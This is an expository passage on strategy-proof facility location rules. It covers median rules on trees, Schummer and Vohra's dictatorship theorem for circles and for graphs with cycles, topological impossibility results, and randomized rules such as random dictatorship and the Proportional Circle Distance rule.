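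Filimonov and Meir turn this into a test without constants. An onto rule on a tree with continuous roads is strategy-proof if and only if, whenever one agent changes its report, the facility stays put or moves along the path between the old report and the new one, in the same direction as the report. When agent 1 changed its report from A6 to C9 in the example, the facility moved from C3 to C5, which is part of that path. A tree with only finitely many locations needs a looser test.

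Groups cannot gain under any of these rules either. If every member of a group prefers b to the outcome a under honest reports, then all their peaks lie on the b side of a. On a path through both points, their honest reports already move the facility as far towards b as the path rule allows, so changing their reports can only leave it at a or move it away from b.

These arguments that lying does not help use only the fact that a is on the way to b, not distances. The rules are therefore strategy-proof for every single-peaked preference, which is why Schummer and Vohra's theorem also holds for this wider class of preferences. As on the line, the theorem does not need to assume that an onto rule uses only the peaks.

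### Danilov's description by repeated medians

Vladimir Danilov reached these rules by a different route in 1994. He did assume that a rule uses only the peaks, and he allowed all single-peaked preferences. As Schummer and Vohra describe his theorem, every strategy-proof rule on a tree breaks down, step by step, into medians of constant rules and dictatorships. Savaglio and Vannucci (2014), in *Strategy-proofness and single peakedness in bounded distributive lattices*, report that Danilov also proved that a rule resists manipulation by individuals if and only if it resists manipulation by groups.

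The construction works because the median of three strategy-proof rules of this kind is itself strategy-proof. Let m be the median of the three outcomes when a given agent is honest. Seen from that agent's peak, at least two of the outcomes are at m or behind it. Otherwise two of them would lie in the branch at m that contains the peak, and the median of all three would lie there too. If the agent lies, each outcome either stays where it is or moves to a point behind its old position. At least two outcomes are therefore still at m or behind it, and so is the median of all three, which means the lie brings the median no closer to the peak. Savaglio and Vannucci prove the corresponding lemma for a class of ordered sets that includes intervals but not trees with junctions.

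On an interval the recursion is easy to write down. For two agents,

f(p₁, p₂) = med( med(c(∅), p₂, c({2})), p₁, med(c({1}), p₂, c({1,2})) ).

The two inner medians are the outcomes agent 1 would get by reporting the left end and the right end, and they are the limits of its choice. Suppose the road runs from 0 to 9, and the constants are 6 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. If agent 1's peak is 8 and agent 2's is 7, the outcome is med(med(0, 7, 3), 8, med(6, 7, 9)) = med(3, 8, 7) = 7.

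On the three roads, agent 3's choice has three limits instead of two. The rule in the table can be written as

f(p) = med( med(u, p₃, v), p₃, w ),

where u, v and w are the farthest points on roads A, B and C to which agent 3 can bring the facility, given the reports of the other two. Each limit is a median rule for agents 1 and 2. For road A it is

u = med( med(A2, p₂, A4), p₁, med(A4, p₂, A9) ),

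and v and w have the same form, with B2, B5, B9 and C3, C6, C9. For the peaks A6, B4 and C5 the limits are u = A4, v = B4 and w = C3. The inner median of A4, C5 and B4 is O, and the median of O, C5 and C3 is C3, as before.

Danilov's description makes it easy to build strategy-proof rules, since any nesting of medians gives one, while Schummer and Vohra's makes it easier to see who has power where. They regard his theorem as a recursive definition of the rules they found.

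### What a junction costs

The table has eighteen entries, but the designer can choose only nine values because each constant appears in two rows. On three unconnected roads, the designer could choose all eighteen separately. In *Unanimous and strategy-proof probabilistic rules for single-peaked preference profiles on graphs*, Peters, Roy and Sadhukhan (2021) prove a related result for trees with finitely many locations: the outcomes for lists with every peak at a leaf determine the whole rule.

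This restriction can be so severe that one choice for one path determines all the constants for another. Suppose that on the path from A9 to B9 the facility goes to the report nearest A9. A single agent at A9 can then keep the facility there, whatever the others report. By consistency, only a coalition of all the agents can bring the facility onto road B or road C. So if some agents report B9 and the rest report C9, the facility must go to O, however many agents report each location.

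*A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) describes the resulting rule for trees with finitely many locations and calls it an *extreme rule*. Given a fixed leaf, the rule takes the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the peaks and chooses the point in that part nearest to the leaf. On a line, this is the leftmost or rightmost reported peak. On a branching tree, it may be a junction where nobody has a peak, as with leaf A9 and peaks B4 and C5.

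Moulin's formula for anonymous rules also does not extend to trees. On the line, the median of n reports and n − 1 fixed votes covers every anonymous onto strategy-proof rule, including the plain median. For three agents on the three roads, the formula would add two fixed votes, leaving at least one road without any. Two agents on that road would have only two of the five votes, so they could not bring the facility there. They can under the plain median, so the formula does not cover that rule. An anonymous rule on a tree may need a different number of fixed votes, or nested medians.

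A rule on a tree can still be both anonymous and efficient. The efficient locations are the points in the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the peaks, because moving the facility from any of them takes it farther from at least one agent. Every strategy-proof onto rule places the facility in this part and is therefore efficient. The plain median and the extreme rules are also anonymous.

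## The circle: why every deterministic onto rule is a dictatorship

On a circle, unlike on a line, the only deterministic rules that are both strategy-proof and onto are dictatorships. Schummer and Vohra proved this alongside their theorem on trees. Below, the circle is a clock face, and the distance between two points is the number of hours between them the shorter way round, which is at most six.

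### Three agents with nothing between them

On a tree, the three paths between three agents' peaks always share a point, and the median rule puts the facility there. But if the peaks are at 12:00, 4:00 and 8:00 on a circle marked like a clock face, the shortest paths are the three arcs between neighboring peaks, and no point lies on all three.

Majority voting doesn't find a centre either. Two of the three agents prefer 6:00 to 12:00, two prefer 4:00 to 6:00, and two prefer 10:00 to 4:00. Likewise, 8:00 beats 10:00, 2:00 beats 8:00, and 12:00 beats 2:00, completing a cycle. Every point on the clock loses to some other point. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports Peters and Lackner's more general result that any pattern of majority wins and losses among the candidates can arise when preferences are single-peaked on a circle.

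The group could still choose the point with the least total distance to the three peaks. If no half of the clock contains all three, this point is one of them. The total distance from a peak is the sum of the two gaps beside it, so the best peak is the one opposite the longest gap.

Agents can manipulate this rule. Suppose their peaks are at 12:00, 5:00 and 6:30. The longest gap runs from 6:30 to 12:00, so the facility goes to 5:00, an hour and a half from the third agent's peak. If that agent reports 7:30 instead, the gap between its report and 12:00 shrinks to four and a half hours. The longest gap is now the five hours between 12:00 and 5:00, so the facility goes to 7:30, only an hour from the agent's true peak. On a line, an agent who exaggerates can only push the median away from its own peak, but here the agent became the central one by reporting a peak farther from its neighbour's.

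### Short arcs behave like lines

Schummer and Vohra's proof begins with arcs so short that the circle looks like a line. An arc is *short* if it is at most an hour and a half long, an eighth of the clock.

As on the line, if an agent moves its report towards the outcome x along the shorter arc, without passing x, the outcome stays at x. The proof is the same.

It follows that if all the reports lie on a short arc, so does the facility. Suppose it lay elsewhere. As on a tree, the agents' routes to the facility can't all share a final stretch, so some agents must reach it clockwise and others anticlockwise. For any two agents who reach it from opposite directions, their routes and the gap between their peaks together cover all twelve hours. The gap is at most an hour and a half and neither route exceeds six hours, so each route is at least four and a half hours long.

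Now let the agents switch to agent 1's report one at a time. After each switch, the facility must still be at least four and a half hours from the peak the agent just abandoned, because otherwise the agent would have gained by lying. The facility therefore stays off the arc, and the same argument applies to the next agent. In the end, everyone reports the same point but the facility is somewhere else, which contradicts unanimity.

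The theorem for the line therefore applies to every short arc, so the rule on each such arc is a generalised median rule. Its constant for each coalition S is the facility's location when S reports the clockwise end of the arc and everyone else reports the other end.

### A coalition's power runs all the way round

Each of these constants must lie at an end of its arc because short arcs overlap. On a line, the constants can also lie anywhere between the ends.

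Suppose that on the arc from 1:00 to 1:30, coalition S can bring the facility part of the way, to 1:10. The longer arc from 12:30 to 1:30 is still short and has its own median rule, which must give the same outcome for the same reports. So S's constant there is also 1:10, and S can hold the facility at any point up to 1:10 even if everybody else reports 12:30. S can therefore bring the facility the whole way to 1:00 on the arc from 12:30 to 1:00.

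Applying the same reasoning to the arc from 12:30 to 1:00 shows that S fully controls the arc from 12:00 to 12:30, then the one from 11:30 to 12:00, and so on anticlockwise. After 24 steps we return to the arc from 1:00 to 1:30, where S must be able to bring the facility all the way to 1:30. So the constant can't have been 1:10. Steps of other lengths let us reach any other short arc, so each coalition wins clockwise either on every short arc or on none.

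On a tree this step fails, because a walk backwards ends at a leaf. On the road from 0 to 9 with fixed votes at 3 and 6, a single agent can bring the facility as far as 3. Walking back from 3 shows only that the agent controls the road between 0 and 3. On a circle, walking back from 3 eventually reaches the points ahead of it, so a fixed vote cannot limit a coalition's power.

The max-min formula on a short arc always returns one of the reports when all its constants are at the ends. The same is then true on the whole circle. Suppose the facility went to a point x that nobody had reported. If all the agents moved their reports towards x, stopping less than 45 minutes short of it, the facility would stay at x. But the reports would then lie on a short arc, where the facility has to go to one of them, not to x.

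### Why the agent in the middle becomes a dictator

The plain median on a line meets every condition so far. Its constants are all at the ends, and with an odd number of agents its outcome is always a peak. The case of equally spaced agents rules it out on the circle.

In the earlier example, agents 1, 2 and 3 have peaks at 12:00, 4:00 and 8:00, and the facility must go to one of these peaks. We assume it goes to agent 1's. If agent 1 reports 1:00 instead, the facility must go to 1:00, 4:00 or 8:00. It must go to 1:00, because otherwise an agent 1 whose true peak is 1:00 could bring it closer by reporting 12:00, which is only an hour away. By the same argument, the facility follows agent 1's report to 2:00 and then to 2:30.

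Agent 3 is still at 8:00, but its shortest route to the facility has changed direction. The route ran clockwise when the facility was at 12:00. Now that the facility is at 2:30, the shortest route runs anticlockwise through 4:00, a distance of five and a half hours instead of six and a half. Agent 3 can therefore move its report along this route to 4:00, and the facility stays at 2:30. All three reports are now on a short arc, with agent 1's at 2:30 and the other two at 4:00. The facility is still at agent 1's report, so agents 2 and 3 together do not win clockwise.

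The mirror image of this argument proves the rest. Agent 1 moves the facility anticlockwise to 9:30, agent 2 moves its report from 4:00 to 8:00, and the facility stays at 9:30 even though two reports are now at 8:00. Agent 1 therefore wins clockwise alone. A coalition wins clockwise exactly when it contains agent 1, so on every short arc the facility goes to agent 1's report.

Agent 1 is also a dictator on the whole circle. If the facility went to some x other than agent 1's peak, everyone could again move their reports close to x, with agent 1 stopping just short of it. On the resulting short arc, the facility would have to be at agent 1's report, not at x.

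On a line with three agents, the middle agent gets the facility only while the other two are on opposite sides, and it can't move to where both are on the same side without passing one of them. On a circle, an agent can make that move without passing either. An agent who gets the facility when the others are on opposite sides must therefore also get it when they are both on the same side, which no majority rule allows.

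The case of two agents is simpler. If the facility is at one agent's reported location, that agent can move their report nearly all the way around the circle, approaching the other agent from either side, and the facility will follow.

### Larger groups

For four or more agents, Schummer and Vohra argue by merging two agents into one. Suppose the theorem holds for three agents, and take a strategy-proof onto rule for four. Requiring agents 3 and 4 to give the same report turns it into a rule for three agents. This new rule is onto because the original rule is unanimous. It is strategy-proof because a joint lie by the merged pair is equivalent to two single lies, one after the other, and neither brings the facility closer to their common peak. So the three-agent rule has a dictator.

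If agent 1 dictates the merged rule, then agent 1 also dictates the original rule. When the original rule picks x, agents 2, 3 and 4 can all change their reports to x without changing the outcome. Agents 3 and 4 then agree, so the merged rule applies, and x must be agent 1's peak. The same argument works if agent 2 is the dictator.

If the dictator is the merged pair, agents 3 and 4, we merge agents 1 and 2 instead. If that pair dictated the second rule, then when agents 1 and 2 report 3:00 and agents 3 and 4 report 9:00, the facility would have to be at both places. So agent 3 or agent 4 alone dictates the second rule, and therefore the original rule. The same argument extends the result from four agents to five, and so on. It can't extend the result from two agents to three, because the two pairs would share an agent, so the three-agent case needed a separate proof.

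### The cost of a dictator

On a circle, as on a line, a dictatorship's total distance can be n − 1 times the lowest possible, which happens when all the other agents share a peak different from the dictator's. Alon and colleagues point out that no deterministic strategy-proof rule on a circle has a smaller worst-case ratio than this, since every onto rule is a dictatorship and rules that are not onto have an infinite ratio. The lower bound of n − 1 also holds on networks with a cycle and branches, since all the peaks may lie on the cycle.

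Moving from a line to a circle raises the best approximation ratio of a deterministic strategy-proof rule from 1 to n − 1. Choosing the dictator at random lowers the ratio to less than 2.

### Weakening the premises

If the rule need not be onto, the group can vote between two points. Each agent's vote goes to 12:00 or 6:00, whichever is nearer to its reported peak, and the majority decides, with ties going to 12:00. This rule is anonymous, and nobody gains by voting for the farther point. But if all the agents want 3:00, the facility ends up three hours from their shared peak.

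A strategy-proof rule with only three possible outcomes must still be a dictatorship. For any two points, a diameter of the circle separates the peaks nearer to one from those nearer to the other. Three points give three such diameters, which cut the circle into six arcs, each with a different ranking of the points. All six rankings are therefore possible, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and the same agent always gets the nearest of the three points.

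A strategy-proof and onto rule must also be a dictatorship on any wider class of preferences that includes all distance preferences. When every agent has distance preferences, the rule has a dictator, say agent 1. Suppose that for some preferences in the wider class, the rule chose a point x that was not agent 1's peak. The other agents could switch, one at a time, to distance preferences with their peak at x, and the outcome would stay at x. Agent 1 could then get its own peak by reporting distance preferences with that peak, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

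Schummer and Vohra expect impossibilities even on trees if the class of allowed preferences is enlarged much beyond single-peaked ones. Among cycles with finitely many points, only short ones are exceptions to the circle theorem. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) cites a result that onto strategy-proof rules are nearly dictatorial on cycles of 22 or more points. Even short cycles stop being exceptions when voters may have a wider range of preferences. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, Kim and Roush in 1980 and Sato in 2010 obtained dictatorship for candidates on a circle when each voter may cut the circle at a different place and have any single-peaked ranking on the resulting line.

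If everyone knows in advance that all the peaks lie on the half of the clock from 9:00 through 12:00 to 3:00, distances between them are the same as on a line, so the median is strategy-proof. A rule that allowed peaks anywhere on the circle and took the median only when the reports happened to fit into some half of the clock would not be strategy-proof, because it would still be onto and non-dictatorial over the whole circle.

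### Impossibilities that do not involve lying

Circles cause trouble even when the planner knows everybody's true peak. *An Impossibility Result in Axiomatic Location Theory* (Hansen and Roberts, 1996) shows that four requirements for a good location are incompatible on every network with a cycle. The choice should depend only on distances, be efficient, treat the users anonymously, and satisfy a weak Lipschitz condition, which limits how far the facility may move when the users move a little. So on these networks, a rule that meets the first three requirements may be very sensitive to small changes in the users' locations.

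The point of least total distance has this defect. Suppose two peaks are at 4:00 and 8:00 and the third is at 12:01. The longest gap is between 8:00 and 12:01, so the facility goes to 4:00. If the third peak is at 11:59 instead, the longest gap is between 11:59 and 4:00, so the facility goes to 8:00. Moving one peak by two minutes moves the facility by four hours.

Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, had found a similar conflict with weaker requirements. On a circle, no rule for two or more agents is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. She traced the difficulty of collective choice partly to the shape of the space of preferences. In her setting, a point on the circle can stand for a preference between bundles of two goods. Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites (2016), in *Solving the Social Choice problem under equality constraints*, describe the model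 in terms of agents who each name a favourite point, as in facility location.

For two agents, one can prove this by counting turns. Let both start at 12:00.

- If the agents go once round the clock together, the facility also goes round once, by unanimity.
- If agent 1 goes round alone while agent 2 waits, the facility ends where it began, so it makes a whole number of turns. Call this number k.
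- If agent 2 then goes round alone, the facility makes k turns again, by anonymity.

If agent 2 lags farther and farther behind, the joint lap gradually becomes the two separate laps. Because the rule is continuous, the number of turns stays the same throughout, so 1 = 2k, which no whole number k satisfies. For n ≥ 2 agents the equation is 1 = nk, which has no whole-number solution either.

Lauwers's *Topological Social Choice* (1999) gives three rules on the circle, each violating only one of continuity, anonymity and unanimity. A rule that always chooses the same point is continuous and anonymous but not unanimous. Averaging the times, measured from 12:00, is anonymous and unanimous but not continuous. Under this rule, two agents who want 11:30 and 12:30 get 6:00, on the opposite side of the clock. The third rule, for two agents, is continuous and unanimous but not anonymous. On a clock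 of radius 1, let s be the straight-line distance between the two peaks. The rule takes a weighted sum of the peaks, with weight s on agent 1's and 2 − s on agent 2's, and chooses the point of the circle in that direction from the centre. Agent 2 has more influence when the peaks are close together, and agent 1 gets its peak when they are on opposite sides of the clock.

Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal then showed, in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, that continuous, anonymous and unanimous rules exist exactly when the space is *contractible*, which means that it can shrink continuously to a single point within itself. The theorem covers a broad class of spaces that includes all the networks here. A tree is contractible because every point can slide along its path towards one chosen point, but a network with a cycle is not. To conclude that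 a space is contractible, their theorem needs a rule for every number of agents. Weinberger (2002), in *On the Topological Social Choice Problem*, proved that for spaces built from finitely many pieces, a rule for a single group size of two or more is enough.

Continuity is the most disputed of these requirements. Lauwers defends it for locations that people can barely tell apart, since a small error in a report should not move the facility far. He also notes that every rule is continuous when the options are separate and easy to distinguish, like candidates in an election, so the requirement then excludes nothing. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) replaces continuity with a monotonicity condition that can still exclude rules when there are finitely many options, and again finds that contractibility is necessary.

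Neither kind of impossibility implies the other. The circle theorem does not assume continuity or anonymity, but it covers only strategy-proof rules. A rule can be continuous, anonymous and unanimous without being strategy-proof. On an interval, for example, the average has all three properties, but an agent can gain by misreporting a location. Only the arguments of Chichilnisky and of Hansen and Roberts exclude manipulable rules with these properties on a circle.

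Their arguments do not apply to rules that treat agents unequally, such as Lauwers's third rule. Only the circle theorem shows that this rule is manipulable. Suppose agent 1 wants the facility at 3:00 and agent 2 wants it at 12:00. The distance s is then √2, and the facility goes to 2:15. If agent 2 reports 1:00 instead, s falls to 1, the two weights become equal, and the facility moves to 2:00, closer to agent 2's true peak.

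## Graphs with both cycles and branches

Most road networks have both loops and dead ends. Schummer and Vohra proved that on every network with a loop, one agent dictates on the loops and on any road that connects them. On the dead-end roads, the other agents can influence the location, but only by stopping the facility short of that agent's peak.

### A ring road with one side road

Their simplest case is a circle with one line segment attached. Suppose a ring road is 12 kilometres long, with its points named like the hours on a clock, and a 9-kilometre side road leaves it at 12:00. Let S4 be the point 4 kilometres along the side road. Schummer and Vohra give this rule:

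- If at least one peak is on the ring, choose the point of the ring nearest to agent 1's peak.
- Otherwise, choose the peak closest to the ring.

Agent 1 is not a dictator. If agents 1, 2 and 3 have peaks S6, S4 and S7, the facility goes to S4, and neither agent 1 nor agent 3 can gain by misreporting. Agent 3 can move the facility only by reporting a point nearer the ring than S4, which moves it farther from S7. Agent 1 can do the same, or can send the facility to any point of the ring, but all of these locations are farther from S6 than S4 is.

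Now suppose agent 2's peak is at 3:00 instead. The facility goes to 12:00, which is 6 kilometres from agent 1's peak. If agent 1 reports 1:00, the facility goes to 1:00, which is 7 kilometres from its peak. Any report agent 1 makes on the side road leaves the facility at 12:00. Agent 2's peak is 3 kilometres from the facility. If agent 2 reports S5, all the reports are on the side road and the facility moves to S5, which is 8 kilometres from its peak. Agent 3 can't change the outcome.

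If agent 1's peak is on the ring, the facility goes there and the other reports have no effect. So nobody can gain by lying in any of these cases.

The plain median would not be strategy-proof on the side road. With peaks S2, S5 and S7, it would put the facility at S5, 3 kilometres from agent 1's peak. But agent 1 can get any point on the ring by reporting it, so it would report 12:00 and get a facility 2 kilometres away.

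The facility must lie between agent 1's peak and the ring, because otherwise agent 1 could gain from the same lie. Suppose the facility went to S7 when agent 1's peak was S5. On a line, an agent cannot change the outcome by moving its report away from it, so the facility would also go to S7 if agent 1's peak were S1. With its peak at S1, agent 1 would do better by reporting 12:00.

In the max-min formula for the line, with 12:00 as the left end, this means that every coalition without agent 1 has its constant at 12:00. The designer can still choose the constants of the coalitions that contain agent 1, except the coalition of everyone. That leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 constants, half as many as on an ordinary road. For three agents there are three:

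| Rule | {1} | {1,2} | {1,3} | Outcome for peaks S8, S5 and 4:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is a dictator | S9 | S9 | S9 | S8 |
| Schummer and Vohra's example | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| An intermediate rule | S3 | S6 | S6 | S5 |

Agent 3's peak is on the ring, so on the side road it counts as a report of 12:00. Under the intermediate rule, agent 1 alone can move the facility out to S3, and agent 2's support moves it farther, to S5.

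### Two rings and the road between them

When a graph has several cycles, each has a dictator by the circle theorem. Schummer and Vohra show that the same agent dictates on all the cycles and on the roads between them. Their term *cycles neighbourhood* means the smallest connected part of the graph that contains all its cycles. If a graph has two cycles joined by a road, the cycles neighbourhood consists of both cycles and that road, but not the dead-end roads that branch off them.

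Let the link run from a junction W on the west ring to a junction E on the east ring. Suppose agent 1 dictates on the west ring and agent 2 on the east ring. If agent 2 reports a point on the east ring just past E and everyone else reports E, the facility goes to agent 2's report. Agent 2 alone can therefore move the facility farther from W on that short stretch.

The proof for the circle showed that anyone who can move the facility forward on one short stretch can move it the whole way on the stretch behind. Applying this repeatedly back along the link, we find that agent 2 can move the facility the whole way on every stretch, including one that starts on the west ring and ends at W. But agent 1 dictates on the west ring and can keep the facility from moving there. The two dictators must therefore be the same agent.

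The walk also shows that this agent can move the facility eastwards anywhere on the link. A walk that starts on the west ring shows the same for westward moves. So on every short stretch of the link the facility goes to this agent's report. The step that extended the result from short arcs to the whole circle then shows that this agent is a dictator over the whole cycles neighbourhood.

On a dead-end road, only one of the two walks is possible. It starts on the ring and shows that agent 1 can always bring the facility back towards the ring. The other walk, which would show that agent 1 can also bring the facility outwards, cannot start because there is no ring at the far end.

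So a small change to a network can greatly limit the available strategy-proof rules. On a straight 9-kilometre road, the plain median is strategy-proof. If the town builds a turning loop of any size at one end, every strategy-proof onto rule must give some agent a veto over moving the facility away from the loop. If it builds another at the other end, that agent becomes a dictator over the whole road.

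### The theorem for all graphs with cycles

Let C be the cycles neighbourhood. The rest of the graph consists of trees, each joined to C at a single point. If several branches leave C at the same point, Rogowski and Dziubiński treat them as one tree. For a tree T joined to C at v, let pᵀ be the list of peaks obtained by moving every peak outside T to v.

Schummer and Vohra's theorem says that a rule f is strategy-proof and onto if and only if there is an agent, say agent 1, and a strategy-proof onto rule f_T for each tree T, such that

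- f(p) = p₁ whenever p₁ is in C, and
- f(p) = f_T(pᵀ) whenever p₁ is in T, and this point always lies on the path from p₁ to v.

No agent can gain by lying under such a rule. If agent 1's peak is on T, reporting a point outside T puts the facility at v or farther away, while an honest report puts it at v or nearer. Reporting a different point of T does not help, because f_T is strategy-proof. The other agents can't affect which tree the facility is on. Those whose peaks are outside T reach all of T through v, so they rank those points as an agent with its peak at v would, and under f_T such an agent cannot gain by lying.

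Rogowski and Dziubiński use the theorem to prove a stronger property of these rules. If an agent moves its report farther from its peak along a shortest path, the facility never gets closer to the peak. So a larger lie in the same direction never leaves an agent better off than a smaller one.

The rules are also efficient. Every location outside T, except v when v is chosen, is farther from agent 1 than the chosen point. Within T, efficiency follows because every strategy-proof onto rule on a tree is efficient.

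### Shrinking the cycles to a point

If we contract the neighbourhood of the cycles to a single point, the network becomes a tree. Schummer and Vohra observe that the rules on the attached trees then combine into one strategy-proof rule for this tree. The rules for graphs with cycles therefore correspond to a subclass of the rules for trees.

For example, three 9-kilometre roads, A, B and C, might leave a ring at 12:00, 4:00 and 8:00. Contracting the ring to a junction O gives the network used as the example for trees. The numerical rule in that example belongs to the subclass, with agent 3 in the special role, because agents 1 and 2 cannot bring the facility onto any road without agent 3. The rule therefore also works on the network with the ring. When agent 3's peak is on the ring, the facility goes to that peak. When the peaks are A6, B4 and C5, the facility still goes to C3.

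The plain median is not in the subclass. If agents 1 and 2 have peaks A5 and A7 and agent 3 has its peak at B4, the median is A5, which is not between B4 and the junction. The same problem arises whichever agent is the special one, since any two agents can outvote the third.

On an ordinary tree, the median rules for different paths have to satisfy the consistency condition, but across a contracted ring they satisfy it automatically, because the facility can only be on the road that contains the special agent's peak. The designer can therefore choose the constants for each of the three roads independently.

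### What the other agents can decide

No deterministic strategy-proof onto rule on a graph with a cycle is anonymous. If agents 1 and 2 swap peaks that lie at different points of the cycle, the facility moves.

Even if all peaks are on dead-end roads, a rule usually has to treat agents differently. Suppose there are two agents, with peaks at A9 and B9. The facility must be on the same road as agent 1's peak, so it changes roads if the agents swap peaks. If the graph has only one dead-end road, a rule can treat the agents alike whenever all their peaks are on that road. A coalition without agent 1 can't move the facility farther from the ring, so equal treatment means that no coalition can unless it includes every agent. The only such rule chooses the peak closest to the ring, as Schummer and Vohra's example does.

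The other agents' influence depends on how much of the network lies outside the cycles' neighbourhood. If the network has no dead ends, as on the plain dumbbell or a figure of eight, the rule is a dictatorship. On a large ring with a 100-metre cul-de-sac, the other agents can move the facility by at most 100 metres, and only when agent 1's peak is in the cul-de-sac. Peters and colleagues found a similar result for rules that choose lotteries on networks with finitely many locations, where random dictatorships are the only rules left if and only if the network has no dead ends.

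At the other extreme, a small roundabout is at the centre of a large tree. The others may then influence the location over nearly the whole network, but the theorem still rules out the median. A planner could treat the roundabout as a single junction, take the median of the resulting tree, and build at a fixed point on the roundabout if the median falls on that junction. This contraction shortens any distance by at most half the roundabout's length, so no agent could gain more than that by lying. The impossibility result holds only because strategy-proofness forbids even gains this small.

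Giving the others influence does not improve the worst case for total distance. Every deterministic strategy-proof onto rule on a graph with a cycle has an approximation ratio of exactly n − 1. Alon and colleagues derived the lower bound from the circle theorem. For the upper bound, let a be the chosen location and y any other. The theorem implies that at least one agent has a on a shortest route from its peak to y. This agent is closer to a than to y by d(y, a), and each of the other n − 1 agents is farther from a than from y by at most d(y, a). The total distance from a therefore exceeds the total from y by at most (n − 2) · d(y, a). Since d(y, a) is at most the first agent's distance from y, and so at most the total from y, the total from a is at most n − 1 times the total from y.

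The influence can still matter. For example, if agent 1's peak is S9 and two other agents are at S2, a dictatorship by agent 1 gives a total distance of 14 kilometres, while choosing the peak closest to the ring gives 7.

### City centre and suburbs

Schummer and Vohra suggest picturing a highway network with cycles around an urban centre and branches into the suburbs. Very roughly, one agent picks either an exact location in the centre or a suburb. If that agent picks a suburb, the other agents settle the exact location there, but the first agent limits how far out it can be. If the others have little interest in the suburb, the facility may be placed where the suburb's road leaves the centre.

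A similar division can appear without a ring road or any other cycle when voters may rank some of the locations in any order. *Probabilistic Fixed Ballot Rules and Hybrid Domains* (Chatterji, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a city whose centre lies between two transport hubs, each with a single railway line out to a suburb. The centre is so densely connected that its residents may rank the central locations in any order. Along the suburban lines, preferences are single-peaked. *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2022) shows that with two voters, every unanimous and strategy-proof rule that uses only the peaks makes one of them a dictator over the central locations.

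*Strategy-proof Rules on Partially Single-peaked Domains* (Achuthankutty and Roy, 2017) studies a line of options on which single-peakedness fails somewhere in the middle. If it fails on several separate stretches, the dictator controls everything from the start of the first to the end of the last, including the parts in between where it holds, just as a dictator on two rings also controls the link between them.

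One of their examples has six political parties ordered from left to right, except that voters disagree on the order of parties 3 and 4. A voter whose favourite is party 2 or party 5 may therefore rank either 3 or 4 second. This makes parties 2 to 5 act like a cycle, with 3 and 4 on opposite sides between 2 and 5. As a result, any unanimous and strategy-proof rule has one voter whose favourite wins whenever it is one of parties 2 to 5. If that voter's favourite is party 1, the other voters can change the winner only to party 2.

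## Lotteries on circles and other graphs

On a graph with a cycle, the total distance under a deterministic strategy-proof onto rule for n agents can be n − 1 times the lowest possible. Lotteries do much better, and on a circle the best ratio proved for every number of agents is 3/2.

### Random dictatorship

The simplest lottery, called *random dictatorship*, draws one of the n agents, each with probability 1/n, and builds the facility at that agent's reported peak. It is strategy-proof in every space because an agent's report matters only if that agent is drawn, and then an honest report puts the facility at the agent's peak. Even an agent who knew the draw in advance would have no reason to lie, so the rule is also universally truthful.

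Alon and colleagues showed that random dictatorship has an approximation ratio of 2 − 2/n. Let y be the best location, sᵢ agent i's distance from y, and T the sum of these distances. If the lottery draws agent j, every other agent i is at most sᵢ + sⱼ from the facility, by the triangle inequality. The total distance is then at most

(T − sⱼ) + (n − 1)sⱼ = T + (n − 2)sⱼ.

The average of sⱼ over all agents is T/n, so the expected total is at most T + (n − 2)T/n = (2 − 2/n)T. The bound is tight when n − 1 agents share a peak and the last agent's peak is at distance 1 from it. The total is n − 1 if the lottery draws the last agent and 1 otherwise, so the expected total is 2 − 2/n. This is 4/3 for three agents and 8/5 for five, and it approaches 2 as n grows.

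Giving the agents unequal chances makes the worst case worse. If the lone agent's chance is w, the expected total is 1 + (n − 2)w. When the chances are unequal, some agent has a chance greater than 1/n, and that agent could be the lone one.

No universally truthful rule has a smaller ratio on a circle. If such a rule has a finite ratio, every deterministic rule it draws from is unanimous and therefore, by the circle theorem, a dictatorship. A rule with a smaller ratio must therefore let agents gain by lying in some draws, though never on average.

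### Weighting agents by the opposite arc

Meir (2019), in *Strategyproof Facility Location for Three Agents on a Circle*, found a rule of this kind, the *Proportional Circle Distance* (PCD) rule. PCD chooses each of the three agents' reported peaks with probability proportional to the length of the opposite arc, which is the arc that joins the other two peaks without passing through that agent's peak. This favours central agents, because a longer opposite arc leaves less of the circle between the agent and the other two.

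Take a clock face again, with peaks at 12:00, 5:00 and 6:30 and distances in hours:

| Peak | Opposite arc | Probability under PCD | Total distance from this peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1.5 | 3/24 | 10.5 |
| 5:00 | 5.5 | 11/24 | 6.5 |
| 6:30 | 5 | 10/24 | 7 |

The expected total is about 7.2 hours, compared with 8 under random dictatorship and 6.5 at the best location.

With these peaks, the agent at 6:30 gains by reporting 7:30 under the rule that always minimises total distance. Under PCD, that lie raises the agent's expected distance from 1.375 hours to 2.125, partly because it makes the distant 12:00 more likely. Reporting 6:00 instead moves 1/24 of the probability from 12:00, which is 5.5 hours away, to 5:00, which is 1.5 hours away. This lowers the expected distance by 4/24 of an hour. But the facility still goes to the agent's own report with probability 10/24, and that report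 is now half an hour from the true peak. This adds 5/24 of an hour, so this lie also leaves the agent worse off.

The same comparison proves that PCD is strategy-proof. Suppose that on a circle of length C, an agent whose opposite arc has length L reports a point a small distance ε from its peak.

- The opposite arc does not change, so the facility still goes to the agent's report with probability L/C. The move therefore costs the agent εL/C.
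- The move shifts probability ε/C from one of the other two peaks to the other. The saving is at most ε/C times the difference between their distances from the agent's true peak. By the triangle inequality, that difference is at most the distance between the two peaks, which is at most L.

The gain is therefore never larger than the loss. For n = 2k + 1 agents, an agent's opposite arc runs between the k-th and the (k + 1)-th reports clockwise from its own. As before, moving the agent's report shifts probability only between the two agents at the ends of this arc, so the proof works for every odd n. If the report passes another agent's, the argument applies separately to the parts of the move before and after that point. With an even number of agents, there is an agent halfway round the clockwise order, so no arc is opposite.

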